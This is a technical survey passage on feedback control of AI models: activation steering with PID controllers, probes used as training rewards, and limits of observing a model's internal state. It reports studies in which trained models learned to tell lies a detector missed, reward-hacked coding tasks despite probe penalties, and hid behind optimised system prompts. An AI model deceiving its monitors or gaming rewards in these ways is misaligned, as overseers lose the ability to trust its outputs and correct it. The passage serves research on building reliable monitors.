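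Errors also accumulate. Feedback can correct a drifting arm, but it can't repair a glass the arm has dropped. If each of 200 actions has an independent 2% chance of an irreversible mistake like this, only 1.8% of attempts succeed.

A fixed push runs this risk at every step. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, tested language-model agents on four benchmarks. One kind of fixed vector, added throughout every task, lowered the average score in all three models, from 30.6 to 22.8 in the largest. Another kind raised the score slightly in two models and lowered it in the third. Building a vector for each task from similar past tasks worked better than either, scoring 36.3 in the largest model. That method is also open loop, so part of the drop came from the choice of vector rather than the lack of feedback.

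### Steering a robot arm

Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot's next movement. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried to make one such model, OpenVLA, move a robot arm higher or faster during its task. They changed the activations of 10 neurons in the MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, and the unembedding matrix shows which words that vector promotes. They looked for neurons whose words were close in meaning to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", then removed by hand those with mixed meanings.

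Earlier work set such neurons to a constant value. Babu and colleagues instead used a PID controller, which adds up multiples of the present error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in error (the proportional, integral and derivative terms). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* applies the same three terms from layer to layer. Here the controller sets the neurons' value once per action:

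α(t) = 4.0 e(t) + 0.5 Σ e + 1.0 (e(t) − e(t−1)), limited to between 0 and 20

The error e is the target minus the arm's actual height or speed. The targets were twice the starting height and a speed of 30 cm/s, and the unsteered arm reached neither. All 10 neurons get the same value, so if the final set includes neurons for both "up" and "down", their effects may partly cancel.

Babu and colleagues trained a second controller by trial and error to set each neuron individually. They trained it separately for each task, starting from the PID controller's pushes. Its reward combined height or speed with a bonus for completing the task.

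They tested both controllers on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with 800 runs per method. These are averages over its four groups of tasks:

| Method | Success, steering height | Average height (m) | Success, steering speed | Average speed (cm/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 71.4% | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Fixed value of 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Fixed value of 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
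| Fixed value of 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 | 1.9% | 12.3 |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Both controllers avoided the collapse that a fixed value of 20 caused (the paper gives the lowest figure as 1.8%). But they hardly steered the arm, which moved no higher or faster on average than without them. A fixed value of 5 did about as well as the PID controller. Babu and colleagues prefer a measure of how far and how long the arm stays above a threshold height, because grasping near the table lowers the average. A fixed value of 10 beat both controllers on that measure.

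The learned controller's extra successes probably come from its reward for completing these same tasks. Chance could also explain the 2.5-point gain for height in 800 runs. The evidence is better for pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a robot-learning data set. When Babu and colleagues ran these tasks in a simulator, the learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 49%.

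The PID controller reads a physical quantity, the arm's actual height or speed, and uses no probe. The experiment therefore shows that an operator can put the actuator inside a network and the sensor outside it, but it doesn't show that internal readings are good enough to control a robot. An operator who can measure height directly doesn't need to estimate it from activations. Speed can't be computed in a single forward pass, as Babu and colleagues point out, because OpenVLA computes each action from the current observation alone. Without a speed sensor, an operator would have to infer speed from successive positions, as an observer does.

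The learned controller reads the activations of the 10 neurons it pushes, and how they have just changed, while it runs. It receives height and speed only through the reward during training. The controller can respond to a later slip of the arm only if the slip changes those 10 activations.

### A push that disappears when it is weak

Prokopiou and colleagues steer their music generator through a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features. Their method adds a vector v, scaled by a strength λ, to the features, keeps only the 128 largest and converts the result back into an activation. If λ is too small, the added values don't make the top 128 and the method discards them. An operator who raises λ gradually therefore sees no effect at first and then a sudden jump.

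Their controller uses an internal reading, the average activation of the 32 features with the largest weights in v. For pitch, the rule is

λ(t) = 1.0 e(t) + 0.05 I(t−1) + 0.01 (e(t) − e(t−1)), limited to between 0 and 3

where I is the sum of past errors. Suppose the cut-off is at λ = 1 and the error stays at 0.6. The proportional term alone gives a push of 0.6 forever. The integral term adds 0.03 per step, so the push passes the cut-off after 14 steps.

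In tests, the average push was 0.66 with the proportional term alone and 1.14 with the integral term added. The full controller raised the average pitch from 68.8 to 72.7 semitones. A fixed push of 3 raised it to 72.3, so the controller reached about the same pitch with 62% less push on average. On a standard measure of distance, the controller's music was also about 5% closer to the reference collection than the music made with the fixed push, but still further from it than unsteered music.

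The cut-off is less sharp than this explanation implies. A fixed push of 0.5, which the cut-off should have removed, still raised the average note length from 8.0 to 12.3 ticks. Passing the cut-off is also not enough to steer effectively. A rule that searched at each step for the smallest push that activated at least one target feature used an average push of 0.01 and barely steered.

The integral term also did little to remove the error. Prokopiou and colleagues limit I to 10, so it can add at most 0.5 to the push. An average push of 1.136 then implies an average error of at least 0.636 (unless the push was often at its lower limit of zero), compared with 0.664 for the proportional term alone. The integral term acted much like a constant extra push. A fixed push of about 1.15 might have worked just as well for pitch, but they tested a fixed push of matching strength only for note length.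 In that test, a fixed push of 1.0 gave longer notes than the controller at about the same average strength (21.2 ticks against 18.9). It also did less damage, scoring 91% for how well the notes fit a single scale, against 85% for the controller.

### Choosing which tokens to push

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix the size of the push and choose which tokens receive it. The operator sets a budget, the share of tokens to push, so that different rules can be compared at the same share. Their simpler rule, CFP, pushes whenever the current reading is below a threshold. The other, CLABS, sets the probability of a push:

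```
e(t) = s* − s(t)
ē(t) = 0.8 ē(t−1) + 0.2 e(t)
p(t) = p₀ + 1.0 e(t) + 0.2 ē(t),  limited to between 0 and 1
```

Here s(t) is the activation's component along the steering direction, in standard deviations from its usual value, and the target s* is 0.75. Eshraghi and colleagues choose p₀ so that the rule meets the budget. The term ē is a leaky integral, in which errors count for less as they age, so a lasting drift raises the probability more than a brief dip does.

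To study stability, they assume that the reading responds linearly to a push:

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) β₀ + g m(t) + noise

where m(t) is 1 if the token gets a push and 0 if not, φ is the share of the reading that carries over to the next token, g is the effect of a push and β₀ is the level to which the reading returns without steering. If κp and κi are the proportional and integral gains and β is the forgetting rate, they prove that the expected error settles when

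0 ≤ φ − gκp < 1 and 0 ≤ gκi < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκp)/β

With their gains (κp = 1, κi = 0.2, β = 0.2), the second condition is easy to meet, and the first requires g to be no larger than φ. They don't report measurements of g or φ, so we don't know whether their loop meets this requirement.

The proof also covers only the case where p(t) stays strictly between 0 and 1. With a proportional gain of 1, the probability goes from 0 to 1 over one standard deviation of the reading. If the readings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, at least 62% of tokens fall outside that range, so for most tokens the rule just switches the push on or off. A runaway is still unlikely because the push has a fixed size. In the linear model, this keeps the reading bounded whenever φ is below 1, although it could still oscillate.

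The leaky integral reduces the remaining error but does not remove it. With φ = 0.5, g = 0.4, β₀ = 0 and p₀ = 0.2, the error settles at 0.30, compared with 0.33 without the integral term.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the rules on two models by using them to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed the text two to three times as much as pushing random tokens did. The table shows the side effects of the toxicity push on Gemma 2 2B. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, and the last column gives the share of steered replies that two language-model judges preferred to the unsteered reply.

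| Tokens pushed | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50% and 52% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57% and 56% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56% and 56% |
| All | 41.2 | 43% and 45% |

With fear as the target, the judges preferred the unsteered replies at this budget, whichever rule chose the tokens.

Most of the benefit comes from the current reading. In a separate test at the same budget, toxicity fell by 0.12 with a constant probability, 0.21 with only the proportional term, which uses the current reading, and 0.24 with both terms. Some of the benefit may also come from larger pushes. After each push, the software limits the activation's component along the steering direction to between 0 and 40. The toxicity push on Gemma is −35, so it lowers a component of 40 by 35 but a component of 5 by only 5. CFP and CLABS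 are more likely to push tokens with large components, so their total push is larger than that of a random rule that pushes the same number of tokens.

### Delay, update interval and limits on the push

A delay reduces how strongly a controller can safely react. Suppose each push shifts the reading permanently, and the controller tries to correct a fraction k of the error at every step. If the effect appears by the next reading, the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. With d extra steps of delay, k must be less than

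2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

which is 1 for one extra step, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. An operator can measure the delay by applying one push at the same point in many saved conversations and averaging the change in the readings that follow.

If a correction takes 10 tokens to have an effect, a controller that updates at every token reacts to the same error 10 times before the readings change. The operator can lower the gain or update less often. Updating less often does not always help. When Prokopiou and colleagues held each push for 4, 8 or 16 steps, the scale score stayed between 84% and 86%. Waiting also lets a robot move further before the next correction. OpenVLA takes about 0.2 seconds per action with the PID controller, and an arm moving at 14 cm/s covers nearly 3 cm in that time.

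Limiting the push protects the output but creates a problem for the integral term called windup. While the push is at its limit and the error persists, the sum of errors, I, keeps growing, and it then takes time to shrink after the error changes sign. For example, with the pitch controller's gains, if the error is 1 for 50 steps and then becomes −1, an unlimited I reaches 50 and the controller keeps pushing the wrong way for about 30 more steps. If I is limited to 10, the push drops to zero at once.

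The robot controller's formula has no such limit, and its targets are so high that the error rarely changes sign. With a height error of 1 metre, α would reach its maximum of 20 after 32 steps, or about six seconds. A fixed value of 20 ruined most runs but the PID controller did not, so the sum probably covers only recent errors. This would be consistent with the control horizon of 20 steps that Babu and colleagues mention.

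Besides limiting the sum, an operator can stop adding to it while the push is at its limit, or use a leaky integral, which gradually forgets old errors. At the forgetting rate in CLABS, an error loses about 90% of its weight after 10 tokens, but a leaky integral leaves some error permanently uncorrected. Raising the target gradually also helps, because it keeps the early errors small. When Prokopiou and colleagues raised the pitch target over 16 steps, the music deteriorated badly and the average pitch reached only 70.1 semitones. The average passed 73 when they used 32 or 64 steps, but was only 71.2 with 256.

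## Using probe readings as a training signal

Steering a model's activations affects one reply or one task. A slower feedback loop uses probe readings to change the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. The model writes a reply, a probe scores it, and the training procedure makes replies with better scores more likely.

A probe reading can be used in training in three ways. Developers can use it to choose which of two replies the model learns to prefer. They can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many replies and learns from their scores. Or they can make it a term in the training loss, so the training procedure directly calculates which change in the weights lowers the reading fastest.

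### Two ways for a reading to fall

Suppose training penalises every reply that a probe flags, and the share of flagged replies falls. Either the model now misbehaves less, or the probe no longer detects the misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is

πr + (1 − π)f

where π is the share of bad replies, r the probe's recall and f its false-positive rate. Take 1,000 replies and f = 1%:

| | Bad replies | Recall | Replies flagged | Bad among the flagged | Bad among the rest |
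| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 300 | 90% | 277 | 270 | 30 of 723 |
| After, if the behaviour goes away | 30 | 90% | 37 | 27 | 3 of 963 |
| After, if the probe stops tracking it | 300 | 10% | 37 | 30 | 270 of 963 |

The probe flags 37 replies in both cases after training. Even if the operator knows f, that count gives one equation for two unknowns, π and r, so the operator needs labels that don't depend on the probe. Labelling only the flagged replies would hardly help, because most of them are bad in both cases. A random sample of 100 from all the replies would contain about 3 bad ones in the first case and 30 in the second.

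### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured which of the two happens when a lie detector helps to label training data. Their data set has about 65,000 conversations. In each, the system prompt contains several facts, the user asks about one or more of them, and there are two possible replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the data to train the detector, a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, read at the last token. With a threshold chosen for 1% false positives, it caught about 91% of lies, and with one chosen for 0.1%, about 68%. (They chose thresholds on about 300 examples, too few to measure a rate of 0.1%.)

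The set-up imitates a company whose ordinary labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while a more expensive labeller reviews whatever the detector flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector's recall is r, the average lie is worth

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

which exceeds 1 only if r is below a third. At any higher recall, a model whose lies were no harder to detect than average would do better by telling the truth.

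Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. The rewards come from a second model, trained to predict the labellers' choices. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns only from the fixed pairs in the data set. These are the results for three trained models, on 100 prompts each:

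| Training method | Detector recall | Replies that were lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the lie rate jumped to over 85% once recall fell below about 70%. That recall threshold is about twice the break-even point of a third, so these models must have learned to tell lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss. The detector used in training did miss nearly all of their lies. With DPO, the lie rate rose gradually as recall fell and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall. Llama had lied in 22% of its replies before this training, so some of the DPO results are little or no improvement.

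Keeping the model close to its starting point could also reduce lying. GRPO subtracts β × KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the probabilities of the model's replies have moved from those of a reference model. With recall of about 70%, the lie rate fell toward zero as β increased, while below β = 0.05 about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With recall of about 91%, β made much less difference, and under DPO it made almost none. Staying close to the reference model helped because that model seldom lied, and would not have helped if it had been dishonest.

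GPT-4o judged which replies were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The 8% in the table is only a rough estimate, because the judge disagreed with human labels 9% of the time. The gap between 8% and 93% is far too large to be due to judging errors.

Improving the reward model raised the detector recall that GRPO needed to produce mostly honest models from about 60% to about 75%. Cundy and Gleave made this improvement by giving the reward model the exact reward for each reply instead of the labellers' choices. (In different parts of the paper, they put the recall needed with the usual reward model at anywhere from 60% to 75%.) They expect larger models to learn from fewer undetected lies, which would raise the required recall further, although models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

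They also tried penalising every flagged reply without a review. Skipping the review saves 48,600 expensive labels for 60,000 pairs, at a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Results were similar up to a recall of about 90%. Above that, the lie rate rose again in preliminary tests, possibly because the threshold flagged many truthful replies and penalising these gave the reward model more information about the detector.

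### Rewarding good corrections

Probes can also reward good behaviour. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their system has four probes:

1. The first finds each factual claim in a long answer.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false (AUC 0.94 on held-out data).
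3. If that probability is high, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. The third probe scores retractions.
4. The fourth scores corrections.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the probes' training data. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the score from the third or fourth probe, multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic. Those two probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check everything.

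Most of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations comes from using the probes while the model runs. The trained model alone hallucinated 10% less. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added 35 points, and the corrected claims themselves added 13. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 candidate corrections and used the reward probes to pick one. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma already hallucinated about 31% less. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web post about the work, puts the effect of insertion at 24.9 points for the untrained model.

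A model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues counted claims. The trained model made 63.4 per answer and the original made 63.6. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The rates of successful correction were about the same whether the reward probes ran on the trained model's own activations or on the frozen copy's, although this check used only one training run.

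The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes learn to accept it, the model is rewarded for making it, and the evaluation counts it as correct. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk. No group outside Goodfire appears to have published a replication.

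### When undetected misbehaviour earns more

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* scored a robot's possible movements using sparse autoencoder features that had been associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing high-scoring movements gave far higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often. This test involved no training, so the model could not have adapted to the score; the features were a poor guide for choosing movements.

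In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task without doing the intended task. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let wrong solutions pass, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. They penalized the model when a probe's score crossed a threshold. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems on average than before training.

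Wong and colleagues compared the probe with artificial monitors made by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can't learn which cases a random error will affect, whereas a probe's errors follow patterns. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

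With the 90% artificial monitor, the average reward was 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Cundy and Gleave also rewarded undetected lies more than the truth, whereas nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured false claims. This difference in rewards may explain much of the difference in outcomes, but Goodfire also used a frozen copy, and none of these experiments tested the two factors separately.

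### Which model the probe reads

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a critique of Goodfire's research programme, objects that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Goodfire's answer is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the score can change only if the text changes. If the probe instead read the model being trained, the score could also fall because the model had come to represent the same text differently.

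To measure how much training changed the representation, Wong and colleagues scored the same text twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the original model's. With their ordinary probe, trained on data from other tasks, the trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a frozen copy of the original model for scoring would have removed any benefit from that change. But it would probably not have prevented the reward hacking, which had become the dominant behaviour before the two scores diverged. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and GRPO still produced models whose lies the detector missed.

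A frozen copy requires a second model in memory and another pass over each reply. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually needs a copy of the starting model anyway, so the extra memory and compute may be small.

### Fixed and retrained probes

A probe with fixed weights gives comparable readings throughout training, but it may not recognise behaviour that appears later, and retraining it requires new labelled examples. Wong and colleagues tested a probe trained on replies from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, hacking did not take hold, and the probe gave the trained model's activations the same score as the original model's. On seven new seeds the probe still suppressed hacking, but it scored the trained model's activations 0.32 lower than the original's. Hacking can therefore disappear while the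 probe becomes less reliable, so a low rate of hacking does not by itself justify keeping the same probe as a monitor.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, using either a text classifier or probes to choose the preferred reply. They then retrained probes to see whether toxicity was still detectable. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

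| Preferred reply chosen by | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes lost less accuracy when probes had chosen the replies, which surprised Wehner and Fritz. However, they ran each condition only once, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 15% differ by four replies. The same text classifier also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final replies. The model in the first row was therefore trained using the classifier that later graded it, and some of its advantage in toxicity may come from the classifier's consistent errors.

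Another experiment added the probe's output to the training loss as a penalty while fine-tuning on toxic comments. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in the loss had AUCs between 0.942 and 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Newly trained probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, so most of the information was still in the activations. But training these new probes required labels collected after fine-tuning, so an operator would have to collect labels again.

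### Held-out probes and fresh labels

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of the training loop. If a held-out probe's readings stay high while those of the training probe fall, the training probe has probably stopped tracking the behaviour. If both fall, the operator still can't tell whether the behaviour has declined or both probes are missing it, because probes trained on similar examples often miss the same cases.

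The final check therefore needs people, or a grader not used in training, to label new replies from the trained model. The sample should be random and include replies that no probe flagged. If 300 randomly sampled replies contain no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the labels are right. If the model will face kinds of prompt in use that were not in training, the sample should cover those too, because the model's behaviour may have changed only on the kinds of prompt where it was penalised.

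## What a loop cannot do when part of the state is unmeasured

A loop can hold its reading exactly on target while another part of the system grows out of control. To see how, change the two-variable example in three ways. The unmeasured q no longer feeds into p, it grows by 10% a step instead of shrinking, and each push now moves it too:

```
p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + u(t)
q(t+1) = 1.1 q(t) + 0.3 u(t)
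y(t)   = p(t)
```

Suppose p starts at 1, q starts at 0, and the operator wants to keep p at 1. Since p loses a tenth of its value at each step, a steady push of 0.1 is enough. The same push adds 0.03 to q at every step, and the additions compound:

q(t) = 0.3 (1.1^t − 1)

| Step | Reading | Push | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 35 |
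| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 4,134 |

Nothing the operator records changes over those 100 steps, and the logged push stays at 0.1. If q still fed into p, the operator would see q's growth in the readings or, if the controller cancelled its effect, in ever larger pushes.

The actuator could prevent this if a second sensor measured q. The push u = 0.1 − (2/3)(q + 0.3) would then bring p to 1 and q to −0.3 and hold them there. On the way, p would fall to about 0.23, because lowering q takes negative pushes. A controller that reads only p would correct that fall as an error.

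In a language model, q might be a loss of fluency or some other tendency that the steering vector strengthens by accident. A real network would eventually limit the growth, but the output could become useless long before then.

### Detectability

The operator could try to track q without a sensor by running the second equation on a computer. The simulation and the real system receive the same pushes, so the pushes cancel in the estimate's error, which follows e(t+1) = 1.1 e(t). A starting error of 0.01 grows to 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. If q instead shrank by a fifth at each step, even a starting error of 1 would fall to about 0.01 after 20 steps, so the estimate would become accurate even though the sensor still misses q entirely.

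Engineers call a system detectable if every part of the state that the readings miss decays to zero on its own. For a linear system, the test is to take each eigenvalue λ of A with magnitude 1 or more, stack A − λI on top of C, and check that the result has rank n. In the example, λ = 1.1 gives the rows [−0.2, 0], [0, 0] and [1, 0], which have rank 1 rather than 2, so the system is not detectable. Detectability is a weaker condition than observability, but it is enough to build an observer whose error decays to zero.

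That result assumes the operator knows how a push affects q. Suppose q shrinks by a fifth at each step and the operator believes the push moves only p. The steady push of 0.1 then holds q at 0.15 while the operator's estimate of q goes to zero. Operators of language models are likely to make this mistake, because they choose a steering vector for its effect on one property and know much less about its other effects.

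An operator also cannot assume that the unmeasured parts of a language model's state decay. Text stays in the context until the window is full, and all later text can depend on it. When Prokopiou and colleagues stopped steering their music generator, the pitch was still high at the end of the piece.

### The half-distance bound

Suppose two states, x₁ and x₂, produce exactly the same readings. A deterministic estimator then has to return the same answer x̂ for both. By the triangle inequality,

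|x₁ − x₂| ≤ |x₁ − x̂| + |x̂ − x₂|

The estimate's errors in the two states add up to at least the distance between the states, so at least one error must be half that distance or more. If q could be either 0 or 35, any estimate is wrong by at least 17.5 in one of the two cases. Random guessing doesn't help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors. A larger estimator or more training data doesn't help either.

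*Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for physical systems with only partial measurements, and explains why an estimator can fail after scoring well in tests. For example, a sensor might return the sum y = c₁ + c₂. If the two quantities were always equal in the training data, an estimator can learn to halve the sum and get both right every time. Its accuracy depends on that correlation, because the reading alone cannot separate the two. When the true values are 8 and 2, it estimates 5 and 5, an error of 4.2. The values 2 and 8 give the same reading and lie 8.5 away from the true values. The error is half that distance, which is the minimum the bound allows.

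A probe's score can also come from such a correlation, and a controller is likely to break it. Steering changes some properties of the activations but not others, so properties that always varied together in the training data may stop doing so once the loop is running.

The estimator's error intervals may not reveal which directions are poorly measured. In one simulation by Dong and colleagues, interval width distinguished well-measured directions from poorly measured ones better than chance overall. But when the estimator had to give estimates for most directions, using interval width to choose which poorly measured ones to omit was sometimes worse than choosing at random.

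### More sensors, more time and test inputs

A sensor on q, or on p + q, would reveal the hidden growth, but a second sensor on p would not, however accurate.

Waiting for more readings helps only if the hidden variable eventually affects them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) trained networks to predict a system from one of its variables. A network that received only the latest value did worse than a transformer that could also use earlier ones, because a history of readings can substitute for unmeasured variables. In the hidden-growth example, waiting does not help because q never affects p.

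A test input is a push or a prompt that the operator chooses because two candidate states would respond to it differently. In a linear system, two states that give the same readings under one sequence of pushes give the same readings under every sequence, so no test input can separate them. A test input may separate such states in a nonlinear system, such as a language model, just as turning an aircraft makes it possible to work out the wind.

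A model's designers can also remove some of the difficulty in advance. Nosrati and colleagues describe versions of Mamba with matrices in a form that makes the hidden state observable from the model's output signals. An operator who records only one probe score, however, still can't count on recovering the state.

### What the output text reveals

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) examined how much of a language model's state an outsider can recover from its text. They use "feelings", by their own account partly in jest, to mean internal trajectories that the text does not reveal. They define the state as the last c tokens, where c is the context window's length. Each new token enters the state and pushes out the oldest, so after c tokens of output the reader has seen the entire state. A reader who also knows the prompt knows the entire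 state from the start. In principle, a reader could compute the activations from the tokens, but would need the model's weights to do so.

This changes when the provider adds a system prompt that the user cannot see. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B one of 100 possible single-token hidden prompts, followed by a visible sentence. The models always wrote their most probable next token. After 100 tokens of output, the largest group of hidden prompts with identical output contained 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama.

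A well-chosen test input made hidden prompts much easier to tell apart. The input was a visible prompt, optimised by gradient descent to make GPT-2's predictions under different hidden prompts as different as possible. With 1,000 possible hidden prompts, the largest indistinguishable group shrank to 1% of them, or about 10. The optimised prompt was not ordinary text, because it could take values between those of real tokens.

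They also built a case much like the hidden growth. For Llama, they optimised a hidden prompt so that the answer to one user question began exactly as it would have without the prompt. The two answers shared one ordinary sentence, then one listed uses of language models and the other told the reader to visit a link. Finding such prompts took less than 10 minutes on old graphics cards. However long an operator watches harmless output, there may be a hidden state that would produce the same output up to that point and then differ at the next token.

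The percentages may not carry over to deployed systems. A real system prompt is often hundreds of tokens long and should affect the text more than one token does. Always taking the most probable token also hides the probabilities, which may differ even when the most probable token is the same. If the model samples its tokens instead, a user can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

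### What internal readings add

Much more information is available inside the network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never give exactly the same activation at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights and ordinary training by gradient descent. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two texts with the same activation. The paper's algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time, trying candidates until the computed activation matches the recorded one. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 128 million trials. SIPIT needs the activations at every position, and the paper leaves recovery from the last one alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the difficulty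 as computational, since the correct answer is unique.

An operator with full activations could therefore identify a hidden system prompt. The result does not extend to a probe, which reduces thousands of values to one. A reading stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000 one-token texts, so some of them must share a reading.

The same counting argument limits the theorem, which assumes infinitely precise numbers. An activation of 8,192 values at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, and a token from that vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 7,700 tokens, there are more texts than possible activations, so some texts must share an activation, although nobody is likely to find such a collision by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding activations to fewer possible values can create collisions.

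The theorem also establishes only that activations differ, not by how much, which is much like knowing the rank of the observability matrix without the Gramian. Two texts with opposite meanings might have activations that differ only slightly along every direction the operator probes.

### Epistemic observability

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that text alone can't show whether a model is honest about what it knows. They call a model honest if it answers a question correctly when an answer exists and abstains when none does, each with probability at least 1 − ε.

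Their first theorem uses a question about a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto that exists in world A but not in world B. A model that receives only the question behaves identically in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to answer with probability at least 1 − ε and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. This is impossible if ε is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

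The proof is correct, but it concerns what reaches the model, whereas Mason and Anand's conclusion is about what the supervisor sees. The same question in the same model gives the same activations in both worlds, so a probe couldn't tell the worlds apart any better than the text could. They also claim that the theorem still holds if the model looks up documents, provided the supervisor sees only text. This doesn't follow, because the documents can differ between the two worlds, and so can the answer.

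Mason and Anand's second theorem covers models that do look things up. A supervisor that can do only a limited amount of checking rewards the model's answers. If some plausible fabrication would take too much checking in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no training can teach the model to give that answer in one world and abstain in the other. The model can't learn the difference from the rewards for that answer, but the proof leaves out generalisation. The model might learn from easily checked questions to abstain when its documents don't support an answer, and then do the same on questions that are hard to check.

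A lemma on stacked judges also applies to control loops. If each judge receives only the previous judge's verdict, later judges can't recover information the first one discarded. Similarly, a controller that receives only a probe's score can't distinguish states with the same history of scores, however complex its rule. The cascades covered earlier avoid this limit because the second classifier reads the original text, a design that Mason and Anand explicitly exempt from the lemma.

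To use more than the text, they propose exporting the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. They tested it on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.757. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes when a judge picks which answers to check. The random column is calculated from the 75.8% of outcomes that were correct without checks, assuming a check removes any error it finds.

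| Answers checked | Picked at random | Picked by length | Picked by entropy | Entropy, plus a lookup for citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 80.6 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| 30% | 83.1 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 91.8 |

Entropy is useful, but its measured advantage over text is smaller than the word "impossibility" suggests. Combined text features reached an AUC of up to 0.70. The models' stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, which Mason and Anand present as a failure of self-report. An operator who reversed those confidence scores would get an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72, if the reversal held on other questions.

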